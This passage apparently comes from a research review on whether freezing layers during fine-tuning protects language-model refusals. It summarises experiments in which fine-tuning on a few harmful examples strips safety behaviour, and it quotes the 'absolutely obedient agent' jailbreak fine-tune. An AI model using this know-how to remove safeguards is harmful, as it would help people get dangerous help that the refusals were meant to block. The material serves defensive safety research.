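| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
| 0–27 | 30, 30 or later, after 30 |

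Some of this shift is automatic. A frozen layer produces the same vectors in both models for the same text, so patching it changes nothing, and the recovery depth must be above the frozen layers. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the recovery depth could have been as low as 18, and it was measured nine or ten layers higher. Patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing.

The two sets of runs together are good evidence of compensation. When every layer was trainable, training also changed layers 18 to 31, but those changes alone were not enough to stop refusals, since the model refused again once it received the original vectors at layer 15. When layers 0 to 17 were frozen, the upper layers received the original vectors from the start, yet the model still stopped refusing. Training must have changed the upper layers in a different way that did not depend on damage in the lower layers.

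Lee and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, copying vectors from the restricted model into the original one. Doing this at layer 28 reduced the original model's refusal rate from at least 93 percent to zero. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 78 to 85 percent, so mixing two models does not alone explain the drop.

Only Llama-3.1-8B showed the long jump to layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, refusal returned two to nine layers above the frozen part. For OLMo-2-7B, the recovery depth was 15 to 18 without a freeze and 18 with one, so its apparent shift is mostly automatic. All six models lost their refusals, so some compensation must have occurred in each, but there is detailed evidence of where it occurred for only one.

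Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that fine-tuning could also get around a different kind of restriction. Limiting how far the weights or internal vectors moved did not prevent harmful fine-tuning from removing safety, which they attribute to the large number of redundant parameters.

In further LoRA runs, Lee and colleagues trained only four layers. Training the lowest four reduced refusal rates to between 0 and 32 percent across the six models, and the judge rated at least half of the replies unsafe in every run. Training the highest four removed most refusals in five of the models. These results support the earlier inference from the architecture that a change at almost any depth can alter the first words of a reply.

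The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which still refused 57 to 69 percent of harmful requests when only its top four layers were trained. When only its last layer was trained, it refused 90 to 96 percent, and the judge rated none of its replies unsafe. Freezing enough layers can therefore protect some models, but Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi lost nearly all of their refusals even when only one layer was trained.

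On Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the matched freeze learned the harmful answers markedly less well than the fully fine-tuned model, but it refused no more often and the judge rated its replies just as unsafe. Its training loss was 0.39 to 0.42, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for full fine-tuning. The loss is an average of negative logarithms, so these figures mean that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 67 percent, compared with about 86 percent after full fine-tuning. This result is evidence against the idea that freezing layers protects refusals, where it does, by making the model learn less.

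Weaker learning is therefore not enough to protect refusals. It could still matter in milder training, because a model may need to learn only a small part of the harmful answers before it stops refusing. The run with layers 0 to 17 frozen had almost the same training loss as full fine-tuning, so its lower share of unsafe replies is hard to explain by a failure to learn the training examples.

### Less harmful replies without refusals

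That lower share of unsafe replies appeared in the LoRA runs too. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rated unsafe after 100 harmful examples.

| Model | All layers open | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
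| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the lower layers made replies less harmful in every model. Freezing the same number of layers in a different range had little effect except in Qwen, where the two ranges overlap. The difference between the two freezes therefore depends on the position of the frozen layers. It is large in OLMo-2-13B but only a few points in Llama-3.1-8B.

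Lee and colleagues examined the 535 replies from the frozen models that the judge rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. Only one was degenerate text. The typical reply was fluent and about 55 words long, and 360 of the 535 contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, one model repeated the request and added that stealing data would be illegal and unethical.

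These models had lost the usual wording of a refusal but could still partly recognize harmful requests. Training on the harmful examples may have changed the upper layers so that replies began like compliant answers, while the frozen layers still represented the request as harmful. That would explain why a reply starts by restating the request and then turns into a warning. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

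The protection is too weak to rely on. Even in the best case, OLMo-2-13B, the judge rated about a quarter to two thirds of the replies unsafe. But the difference between the two freezes supports Li and colleagues' view that some layers matter more than others.

### A few harmful examples among many ordinary ones

Freezing did protect refusals when the training data contained little harmful material. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions, and varied the number of harmful ones. All the runs used LoRA, so they do not show what full fine-tuning would do with the same data. The table gives refusal rates.

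| Harmful examples in 100 | All layers open | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

After training on five harmful examples, the model kept most of its refusals if the lower layers were frozen, but almost none if the same number of layers were frozen elsewhere. The judge rated 8 to 16 percent of replies unsafe with the lower layers frozen, compared with 80 to 90 percent with the other layers frozen and 78 to 94 percent when all layers were trained. None of these models refused the harmless test requests, so freezing the lower layers had not made the model refuse everything. With 15 harmful examples, nearly all of the benefit of freezing the lower layers disappeared.

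Lee and colleagues also measured how well each model had learned the ordinary task by its loss on held-out reference answers. With five harmful examples in the data, the loss fell from 1.94 before training to 1.44–1.53 with all layers open and 1.52–1.56 with the lower layers frozen. The model with frozen lower layers learned slightly less, but the difference is small compared with the gap in refusals. The loss fell furthest under the matched freeze, to 1.35–1.37.

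The comparison is imperfect because the matched freeze also led to better learning. Some of its extra damage could come from faster learning, since training the lower layers seems to work well for this task. Lee and colleagues did not stop the runs at equal task gain, so they cannot fully separate this effect from that of the frozen layers' position.

Training on small, entirely harmful datasets gave similar results for some of the other models. The number of examples varied by model because some lost their refusals more easily than others.

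| Model | Harmful examples | All layers open | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On OLMo-2-7B and Llama, the lower freeze kept refusals near their original level and did far better than the matched freeze. On Yi, both freezes left only eight of the 48 layers trainable and worked about equally well, which suggests that training fewer layers was enough to protect its refusals. The number of trainable layers may also have mattered for the smaller OLMo model, since the matched freeze preserved up to half of its refusals.

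For Llama, freezing the lower layers still preserved refusals with ten harmful examples in the training data, but not with 25. Freezing therefore seems to raise the amount of harmful data needed to remove refusals. That could help a company whose customers' data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, it would not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

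### Why Li and colleagues saw more protection

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Lee and colleagues say the earlier evaluation used backdoor or ordinary instruction data. That description is accurate for the main experiments but omits the runs that mixed in harmful examples, where Li and colleagues had already seen the protection weaken as the share of those examples grew.

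Those runs were also milder than the later retest. Both groups fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, but Li and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary ones. When they trained every layer, their model still refused almost half of the harmful requests, whereas the model in the retest refused at most 13 percent. Li and colleagues therefore tested the safety layers under conditions in which Lee and colleagues also found that freezing layers could help.

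How well freezing layers protects refusals may depend more on the proportion of harmful examples in the data than on their number. In Li and colleagues' runs, harmful examples made up about 5, 9 and 17 percent of the data, and the protection went from strong to weak as that share rose. Lee and colleagues saw a similar decline between 5 and 15 percent, although their datasets contained only 5 and 15 harmful examples, compared with 50 to 200 in Li and colleagues' runs. Ordinary examples may help maintain refusals, or the agreement may be a coincidence, because the models, frozen layers and training methods all differed.

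Lee and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, unlike the attacker Li and colleagues describe. This difference matters little here, because the training in the later experiments minimised the ordinary training loss over the unfrozen layers, with nothing added to get around the freeze. A customer who knew nothing about the frozen layers could submit the same data and get the same result. Li and colleagues' other assumption, that the company filters out openly malicious examples, matters much more.

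Lee and colleagues' lower freeze on Llama-3.1-8B included layers 6 to 12, the safety layers of the closely related Llama-3-8B, while their matched freeze left those layers trainable. The lower freeze protected refusals against a few harmful training examples and the matched freeze did not, which fits reasonably well with the idea that the middle layers matter most. However, any other part of layers 0 to 13 could have produced the same difference, since all of these layers were frozen in one run and trainable in the other.

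Lee and colleagues did not test Li and colleagues' main result, that freezing the safety layers preserves refusals during full fine-tuning on ordinary data. They did no full fine-tuning on purely benign data, and their low-dose runs used LoRA. For ordinary data, the evidence that position matters still comes from Li and colleagues' single runs.

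## Changed features in the lower layers as an explanation

The lower layers of a chat model turn a request into internal vectors, and the later layers turn those vectors into a refusal or an answer. Harmful requests pass through the same lower layers as ordinary ones. An update to these layers that helps with medical questions can therefore also change the vectors for a request for bomb-making instructions, even if the training data never mentions bombs. If the later layers no longer receive the vectors that normally trigger a refusal, the model may answer. On this account, full fine-tuning weakens refusals because it changes the lower layers, and freezing those layers should help preserve the refusals.

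The argument comes from transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a smaller task. They call the network's internal vectors "features".

### A theorem about a new output layer

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained image network. Both start by adding a new output layer, or "head", usually with random weights. Full fine-tuning then trains the whole network, while linear probing trains only the head.

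The theorem covers a network with two linear layers. For an input x, the features are Bx and the output is v·Bx, where B is a matrix and v is the head. The pretrained B is close to an ideal matrix B*, which gives the correct output when combined with an ideal head v*. The training inputs cover only some directions in the input space.

The gradient for B is built from the training inputs, so training changes B only along the directions those inputs span. An input at right angles to all of them keeps the same features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in features "feature distortion". The head, which applies to every input, adapts to the altered features of the training inputs and can then give wrong outputs for inputs whose features stayed the same.

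They prove that, at every point in full fine-tuning, the average squared error on inputs from a different distribution satisfies

√error ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how strongly the new inputs cover their least common direction, k is the number of features, and w* is the correct overall map from input to output. The number c, which must be positive, is the cosine of the largest angle between the directions B uses and those missing from the training data. The error in the pretrained features is ε. The most important term for chat models is φ, which measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct head v\*: φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

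The proof relies on the head and the features changing together. The features stay fixed in the missing directions, so the model can be right there only if the head ends up close to v*. If the head starts far away, it has to move a long way, which also moves the features of the training inputs a long way and causes errors on those inputs. Stopping early doesn't avoid the problem because the bound holds throughout training. Linear probing has no such error when the pretrained features are perfect.

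Kumar and colleagues then tested real image networks on ten datasets that differed from the training data. In one test, a network trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

| Method | Accuracy on images like the training images | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

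Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training images closely. Full fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were poor, with 71 percent accuracy on unfamiliar animal images versus 66 percent for linear probing.

One measurement is more relevant to refusals than the theorem is. Full fine-tuning on an animal dataset moved the features of images like the training ones by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of images from outside the training distribution by 0.0167, almost 90 percent as far. In the linear model, inputs unrelated to the training data keep their features. If chat models behave more like this real network, ordinary training data could well change the features of harmful requests.

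### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps its trained output matrix, so there is no random head. When φ is zero, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't constrain the error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the features are perfect and linear probing has already trained the head, full fine-tuning causes no error outside the training data. In the animal experiment, training the head first reduced feature movement to 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for different ones.

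A chat model falls between these two cases. Its output matrix already works well for language in general, but not necessarily for the new task. The theorem gives little reason to expect severe distortion but doesn't rule it out.

The goals also differ. Kumar's team wanted the network to apply the new task correctly to unfamiliar inputs. A developer who wants to preserve refusals needs the model to keep refusing harmful requests even as its responses to ordinary requests change. The method that generalizes best on the new task may also change old behaviour the most.

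A small network shows the difference. Let

B = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and v = (1, 1).

The input (1, 0) has features (1, 0) and output 1. The input (0, 1) has features (1, 1) and output 2. Training raises the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 2 and never uses (0, 1).

| What training changes | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Output weights only | 2 | 3 |
| B only | 2 | 2 |
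| Both, in one gradient step | 2 | about 2.30 |

If only the output weights change, they move in the direction of the trained input's features and become (2, 1). The untrained input also has the first feature, so its output rises to 3. If only B changes, gradient descent adds 0.5 to both numbers in its first column. The output for the untrained input depends only on the second column of B, so it stays at 2.

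When both change, a step of size s gives output weights of (1 + s, 1) and a first column of (1 + s, s). The trained output is (1 + s)² + s, which equals 2 when s is about 0.303. The untrained output is 2 + s, or about 2.30. With many tiny steps instead of one, the untrained output is about 2.35.

Suppose the output for (0, 1) measures how strongly the model tends to refuse a harmful request. Training only the features preserves this output exactly, while training only the output weights, as in linear probing, changes it most. If the new task requires an output of 3 for that input, only linear probing produces the correct output.

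The order can also reverse if the upper-right entry of B is −1 instead of 1 and the untrained input is (1, 1). That input has features (0, 1) and an output of 1. Training only the output weights now leaves this output at 1, training only B raises it to 2, and one step on both raises it to about 1.70. The two inputs overlap, but their features are at right angles, so a change in B affects the outputs for both inputs, while a change in the output weights can affect only one. A chat model may be closer to this case, since harmful and ordinary prompts share a template and many words but have different internal vectors.

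For a single training example and small enough steps, the effect of training both parts always lies between the effects of training each part alone, so training both is never the most disruptive choice. This rule need not hold for real networks, which have many layers and training examples. Still, it makes it less surprising that Li and colleagues found that freezing the earliest layers sometimes weakened refusals further.

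### An experiment that froze the lowest layers

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the lower-layer explanation to refusals. They argue that a model can do badly on an old task without losing the knowledge it needs, because training may disrupt only its ability to apply that knowledge. They call this ability "task alignment" and the resulting drop in performance "spurious forgetting".

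Their main evidence comes from a model they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, then taught to answer questions about some of them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

To check whether the model had lost the old facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure brought accuracy back to 96 percent. The model had kept most of the old facts but could no longer retrieve them.

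The updates in the first 150 steps lay in almost the same space of directions as those that had taught the model to answer the old questions. Zheng's team interpret this as the new training undoing the earlier training. Later updates moved into a different space, especially in the lowest layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors. Changes in the features seemed to start in the lower layers and spread upwards.

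They also analysed a simplified network of L linear layers with residual connections. If each layer's original matrix has size at most δ and its update has size at most η, the change in the final vectors is at most about

L · η · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖X₀‖

where X₀ is the input. Freezing layers reduces the number that contribute to this change. The bound gives no special role to the lowest layers, however, because it would shrink by the same amount if an equal number of higher layers were frozen. The case for freezing the lowest ones comes mainly from the measurements.

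Freezing did help with the biographies. With the lowest seven layers and the token table frozen, the model answered 44 percent of the old questions correctly, compared with 11 percent under full fine-tuning. Both models answered 99.9 percent of the new questions correctly, so slower learning cannot explain the gap. Mixing in 20 percent of the old data worked much better than freezing, with 77 percent accuracy on the old questions.

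For the safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for only ten gradient steps on the ten conversations that Qi and colleagues had used to teach it to be an "absolutely obedient agent", or AOA. They then sent the model harmful requests addressed to AOA and counted the replies that were not refusals.

| Layers frozen | Replies without a refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 99.80% ± 0.20 |
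| Lowest three | 79.61% ± 6.53 |
| Lowest six | 1.15% ± 0.16 |

The figures are averages over three seeds. Freezing six layers protected refusals to a very large degree, but this may be partly because the model learned less. The fully fine-tuned model began its replies with "Of course. I am AOA, your absolutely obedient agent." None of the five published replies from a model with frozen layers mentions this identity. Zheng's team found in the biography experiments that freezing more layers slowed learning, and a model trained for only ten steps has little time to catch up. Testing whether the frozen model adopts the AOA identity when answering harmless requests would help show whether freezing protected the refusals or the model failed to learn.

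The experiment also lacked a comparison run that froze six other layers under the same conditions. Li and colleagues had frozen the same six layers of the same model during a longer run on ordinary data, and the model became more harmful than under full fine-tuning. The data and the length of training differed, and Zheng's team also froze the token table, so each result could be correct in its own setting. Together, the two results rule out a general recommendation to freeze the lowest six layers. Zheng and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that freezing is a defence against jailbreaks.

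They also found that refusals were easy to restore. Once nearly all refusals were gone, they trained the model on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals written by the original model. The share of replies without a refusal fell from 99.80 to 0.77 percent. This quick recovery suggests that much of what supports refusal had survived, though ten examples might also teach a capable model to refuse from scratch. Training the pretrained Llama-2-7B on the same examples would test this. One of the ten requests asked how to evict a tenant legally, and the training answer refused it, so we would also need to count how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests to show that it had not learned to refuse too much.

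### A distinction that survives harmful fine-tuning

To examine the features themselves, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the original model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, in this case the vector at the last token of each prompt. They then applied it, without retraining, to models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the results do not directly describe full fine-tuning.

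The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the probe's ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, four depths and three seeds, the AUROC after fine-tuning ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Harmful prompts still usually scored higher than harmless ones, even though the models had lost nearly all their refusals.

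The probe was much worse at classifying prompts as harmful or harmless. Its original threshold classified 50 to 95 percent of the prompts correctly, and 60 percent or less in 49 of the 72 measurements. Accuracy was generally lower where fine-tuning had moved the scores further. AUROC can be high even when the threshold is useless, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged but can put almost every prompt below the threshold.

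In another test, the probe's scores moved toward "harmless." Two thirds of the prompts were harmful, but the original threshold sometimes classified only about a third of all prompts correctly, the same result as labeling every prompt harmless. Lee and colleagues chose a new threshold using only harmless prompts. On fresh prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 60 to 71 percent. The same adjustment made the probe slightly less accurate on a model fine-tuned on harmless data. A shift in the scores therefore explains part of the problem on Llama, but correcting the threshold does not restore the model's refusals.

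Two results weaken the high AUROC as evidence that the safety features survived. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached about 0.84, although the probe beat it in 67 of the 72 measurements. More importantly, the classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained on models without refusal training ranked the prompts almost as well as those trained on the aligned versions.

If the distinction survives fine-tuning, it therefore shows mainly that knowledge from pretraining has survived. A probe could miss the loss of whatever refusal training added. A probe also shows only that a vector contains information, not that the later layers use it.

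### Lost features or a changed response

Research on factual recall may explain how a model can keep information but stop showing it in its behaviour. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on old facts with answers from both halves of a vocabulary, then on new facts with answers from only one half. Recall of old facts with answers from the other half collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and later declined slowly.

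Because the facts shared part of their input vectors, learning each new fact pushed the internal vectors of the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to the size of the shared part. This common shift favoured the answers in the new data but barely changed the old facts' positions relative to one another. Once the network had learned the new facts individually, its normalization layer, which keeps the vectors at a fixed length, shrank the shift again. Palit and colleagues also found that subtracting the shift prevented the collapse in a transformer trained on synthetic data.

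The probe results resemble such a shift, since the scores moved as a whole but mostly kept their order. Fine-tuning data in which every answer begins with agreement could push all prompts towards the same few opening words. But Palit's experiments concern facts, and refusals may not behave the same way. After harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues added the direction associated with refusal back to the model's internal vectors, and this restored few refusals. Reversing a shift along this one direction was therefore not enough to undo the effect of the fine-tuning.

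The experiments on recovery depth showed that the later layers could still refuse when they received the original model's complete vectors, so changes to the features mattered in those runs. Calling the features "lost" is misleading because they still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the vectors in ways that stopped the later layers from refusing.

But refusals can disappear even if the features in the lower layers don't change. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful fine-tuning still removed its refusals, so the upper layers must have learned to respond differently to unchanged features.

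The lower-layer explanation remains more plausible for ordinary data, which contains no examples of complying with harmful requests for the upper layers to learn from. Researchers could test it by applying the same probe to models fully fine-tuned on ordinary data until their task scores are equal. If changed features are the cause, models whose probe scores shift further should refuse fewer harmful requests, and replacing their lower-layer vectors with those from the original model should restore the lost refusals.

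## Learning rate and equal task gain

Full fine-tuning might weaken refusals more than partial unfreezing for reasons unrelated to which layers change. Its learning rate may be too high, or the fully fine-tuned model may have learned more of the new task. In either case, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer training steps should keep most of the refusals, and freezing layers would add little protection.

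### Gentler full fine-tuning

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers had blamed on ordinary data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one update. When a setting slowed learning, they made more passes through the data. They counted a reply to a harmful request as unsafe if it had no refusal phrase, and used MT-Bench to check that the models were still useful.

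Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation each preserved refusals better. Together, better settings reduced the share of unsafe replies from 15.96 to 4.62 percent, consistent with 83 and 24 replies to the 520 requests in AdvBench. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share stayed high however long training lasted. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.56 to 8.56 percent, and the MT-Bench score, about 3.9 out of 10, was as good or better.

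Kim and colleagues explain this with a "safety basin", a region around the aligned weights where a model keeps its refusals. Large or noisy steps can carry the weights out of this region early in training. The gentler runs made extra passes through the data, so it is less likely that they kept their refusals only because they trained less. But MT-Bench is an imprecise check on this because it tests general conversation, which both models could already do, so a run that learned little from Dolly could score as well as one that learned a lot.

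The choice of data mattered at least as much as the training settings. Training on Alpaca led to 18.46 percent unsafe replies. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of ordinary instructions, led to none, and training on 50,000 led to 0.19 percent. At similar dataset sizes, the ORCA models also scored higher on MT-Bench than those trained on Dolly or Alpaca. An experiment that tested layer freezing only with ORCA would have found almost no loss of safety for freezing to prevent.

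Kim's team reduced the unsafe share further, to about 2.7 percent, by keeping a running average of the weights:

average after step t = η × (average after step t − 1) + (1 − η) × (weights after step t)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. Training continues on the ordinary weights, and the developer keeps the averaged weights at the end. The method needs no safety examples, and Kim and colleagues report comparable task performance.

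Part of the benefit may come from making the overall change to the weights smaller. If η is 0.99 and the weights move steadily in one direction, their moving average lags about 99 steps behind, much as if training had stopped earlier. If the average starts at the aligned weights, those weights make up 37 percent of it after 100 steps but almost none of it after 1,000. In a long run, the method must therefore work mainly by lagging behind and by smoothing out steps that cancel one another.

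Lee and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly on Llama-3.1-8B, after LoRA training on 100 harmful examples had removed all of its refusals. They shrank the update to each matrix to less than a fifth of its length without changing its direction. The refusal rate rose from zero to between 28 and 78 percent, compared with 92 to 96 percent before fine-tuning. The length of an update therefore matters, but shrinking it also removes much of what the model learned, so this test does not compare refusals at equal task gain.

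### When both methods share a learning rate

The earlier toy network with blocks A and B shows how a shared learning rate can distort a comparison. The task requires a + b = 1, so let the task loss be ½(a + b − 1)². With learning rate r, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 2r if both blocks are trained, and by 1 − r if only one is. The table shows the size of the error after five steps, if it starts at 1.

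| Learning rate | Both blocks open | One block open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 5.38 | 0.0003 |

At the lowest rate, the network with one trainable block learns less, which could be enough to make it look safer. At the highest rate, it learns the task almost perfectly, while full fine-tuning overshoots by more at every step. After five steps, full fine-tuning has moved each block by 3.19 and raised the safety loss by about 56. Training with B frozen raises the safety loss by 5 at the same rate, and freezing the other block does less damage. At a rate of 0.5, however, full fine-tuning would have raised the safety loss by only 1.375.

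The distortion should be smaller when a developer freezes only a few layers. If the toy network had n equal trainable blocks, training would become unstable at learning rates above 2/n, so freezing 7 of 32 blocks would raise the limit by 28 percent. These exact limits don't apply to chat models, whose optimisers usually adjust the size of each step, but the bias is probably in the same direction.

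Li and colleagues list one learning rate for each model and no separate rate for the runs with frozen layers. For the data without harmful requests, they used 1 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama-3 and gemma-2b, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama-2 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for Phi-3. These rates are 2 to 12 times the rate that Kim and colleagues call high, and each batch had only four examples. A lower rate might therefore have preserved many more refusals in the fully fine-tuned models.

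The shared rate is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of freezing. If it did, freezing the larger group of later layers should have protected refusals even more in three of the four models, but it protected them much less. Freezing the safety layers also helped when Li and colleagues added harmful examples and lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵, which was 1/30 of the earlier rate for Llama-2 and 1/60 of the earlier rate for Phi-3.

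Training too hard is an even less likely explanation for the results of Lee and colleagues, in which freezing did not preserve refusals. The learning rate times the number of steps is a rough estimate of how far training could move a weight.

| Full fine-tuning runs | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ordinary data | 1–6 × 10⁻⁴ | 750 | 0.075–0.45 |
| Li and colleagues, some harmful data | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 788–900 | 0.008–0.009 |
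| Lee and colleagues, only harmful data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 75 | 0.0015 |

The comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, and Lee and colleagues used the Adafactor optimiser, which may scale its steps differently. Even so, the runs in which refusals almost vanished appear to have had the gentlest training of the three groups. Those runs trained only on harmful requests with compliant answers, so a short update towards compliance was enough.

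Lee and colleagues also used one learning rate for full fine-tuning with and without frozen layers. The model with its upper layers frozen learned less but still lost its refusals. If a shared rate favours the model with fewer trainable layers, it should have made freezing look better than it is, so this failure is more convincing.

Both groups trained Llama-2 three times on each of 100 harmful examples, but Li and colleagues used half the learning rate and added 1,000 ordinary examples. Either difference could explain why their fully fine-tuned model kept more of its refusals, so the two results are hard to compare.

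### What similar task scores can rule out

In Li and colleagues' experiments, models with frozen safety layers had higher Rouge-L scores than fully fine-tuned models in 10 of the 12 comparisons on data without harmful requests. The main exception was Llama-2 on ordinary data, where the frozen model scored 0.248 and the fully fine-tuned one scored 0.270. These results suggest that full fine-tuning did not usually weaken refusals by teaching the model more of the task, though freezing may have protected Llama-2 on ordinary data partly by limiting what it learned.

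These scores are good evidence that full fine-tuning didn't simply learn more, but they are consistent with its learning rate having been too high. Too high a rate can hurt both task performance and refusals. The similar MMLU scores rule out a general collapse in most of the models, but not a milder problem that mainly affects refusals.

A direct test would be to lower the learning rate for full fine-tuning, adding passes through the data if necessary, until the fully fine-tuned model's task score matched the best score of the model with frozen layers. If the fully fine-tuned model still refused fewer harmful requests, the learning rate could no longer explain the gap. This is worth trying because Kim and colleagues removed about 70 percent of the unsafe replies by using better settings, without freezing any layers.

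### Comparing models that have learned the task

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first decide what a model is supposed to learn, then choose training settings by how well the model learns it. They compared LoRA with Safe LoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to keep it close to directions associated with safety training. The experiment shows how much the choice of a stopping point can affect a comparison of fine-tuning methods, but it does not compare full fine-tuning with freezing layers, because neither method updates every weight.

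The experiments used two Llama and two Qwen models and four training tasks: school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no reading questions. Each model was trained on each task with two ranks and two choices of which matrices to adapt, and tested after each of five passes through the data. The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests from four collections, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

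The LoRA results are for the version of each model with the highest task accuracy, which is the one a developer would select. The Safe LoRA results cover both the most accurate version and the least harmful one. The selected versions may differ in accuracy, so this is not a comparison at strictly equal task gain. Each table cell gives the accuracy and then the harmful rate, in percent.

| Model and task | Before | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
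|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science reasoning | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B, science reasoning | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

The least harmful Safe LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B gained less than 4 points of accuracy in mathematics, compared with more than 22 for the LoRA model. The most accurate Safe LoRA version was nearly as good at mathematics as the LoRA model and had less than half its harmful rate. On science reasoning, however, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than the LoRA model.

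Safe LoRA had a lower harmful rate than LoRA in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task when the researchers selected its least harmful version, but in only 11 when they selected its most accurate version. A study of frozen layers could produce the same kind of reversal if it trained every model for a fixed number of steps without checking how much each had learned.

The rate of harmful responses generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average. These runs used LoRA, but if full fine-tuning follows a similar path, a short experiment could measure the model when it is most harmful.

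Training on very short answers caused a different problem. After learning to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, Qwen-3-4B often answered harmful requests the same way. The judge rated many of these replies unsafe, although they gave the user no help. The most accurate LoRA version therefore had a harmful rate of 48.7 percent, up from 27.0 percent before training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring how coherent the replies are, to avoid mistaking a loss of ability for a loss of safety.

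The choice of test questions could also reverse a result. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on one of the four collections of test questions and more harmful on another. A single benchmark may therefore not be enough to show that one training method is safer than another.

### How large a difference must be

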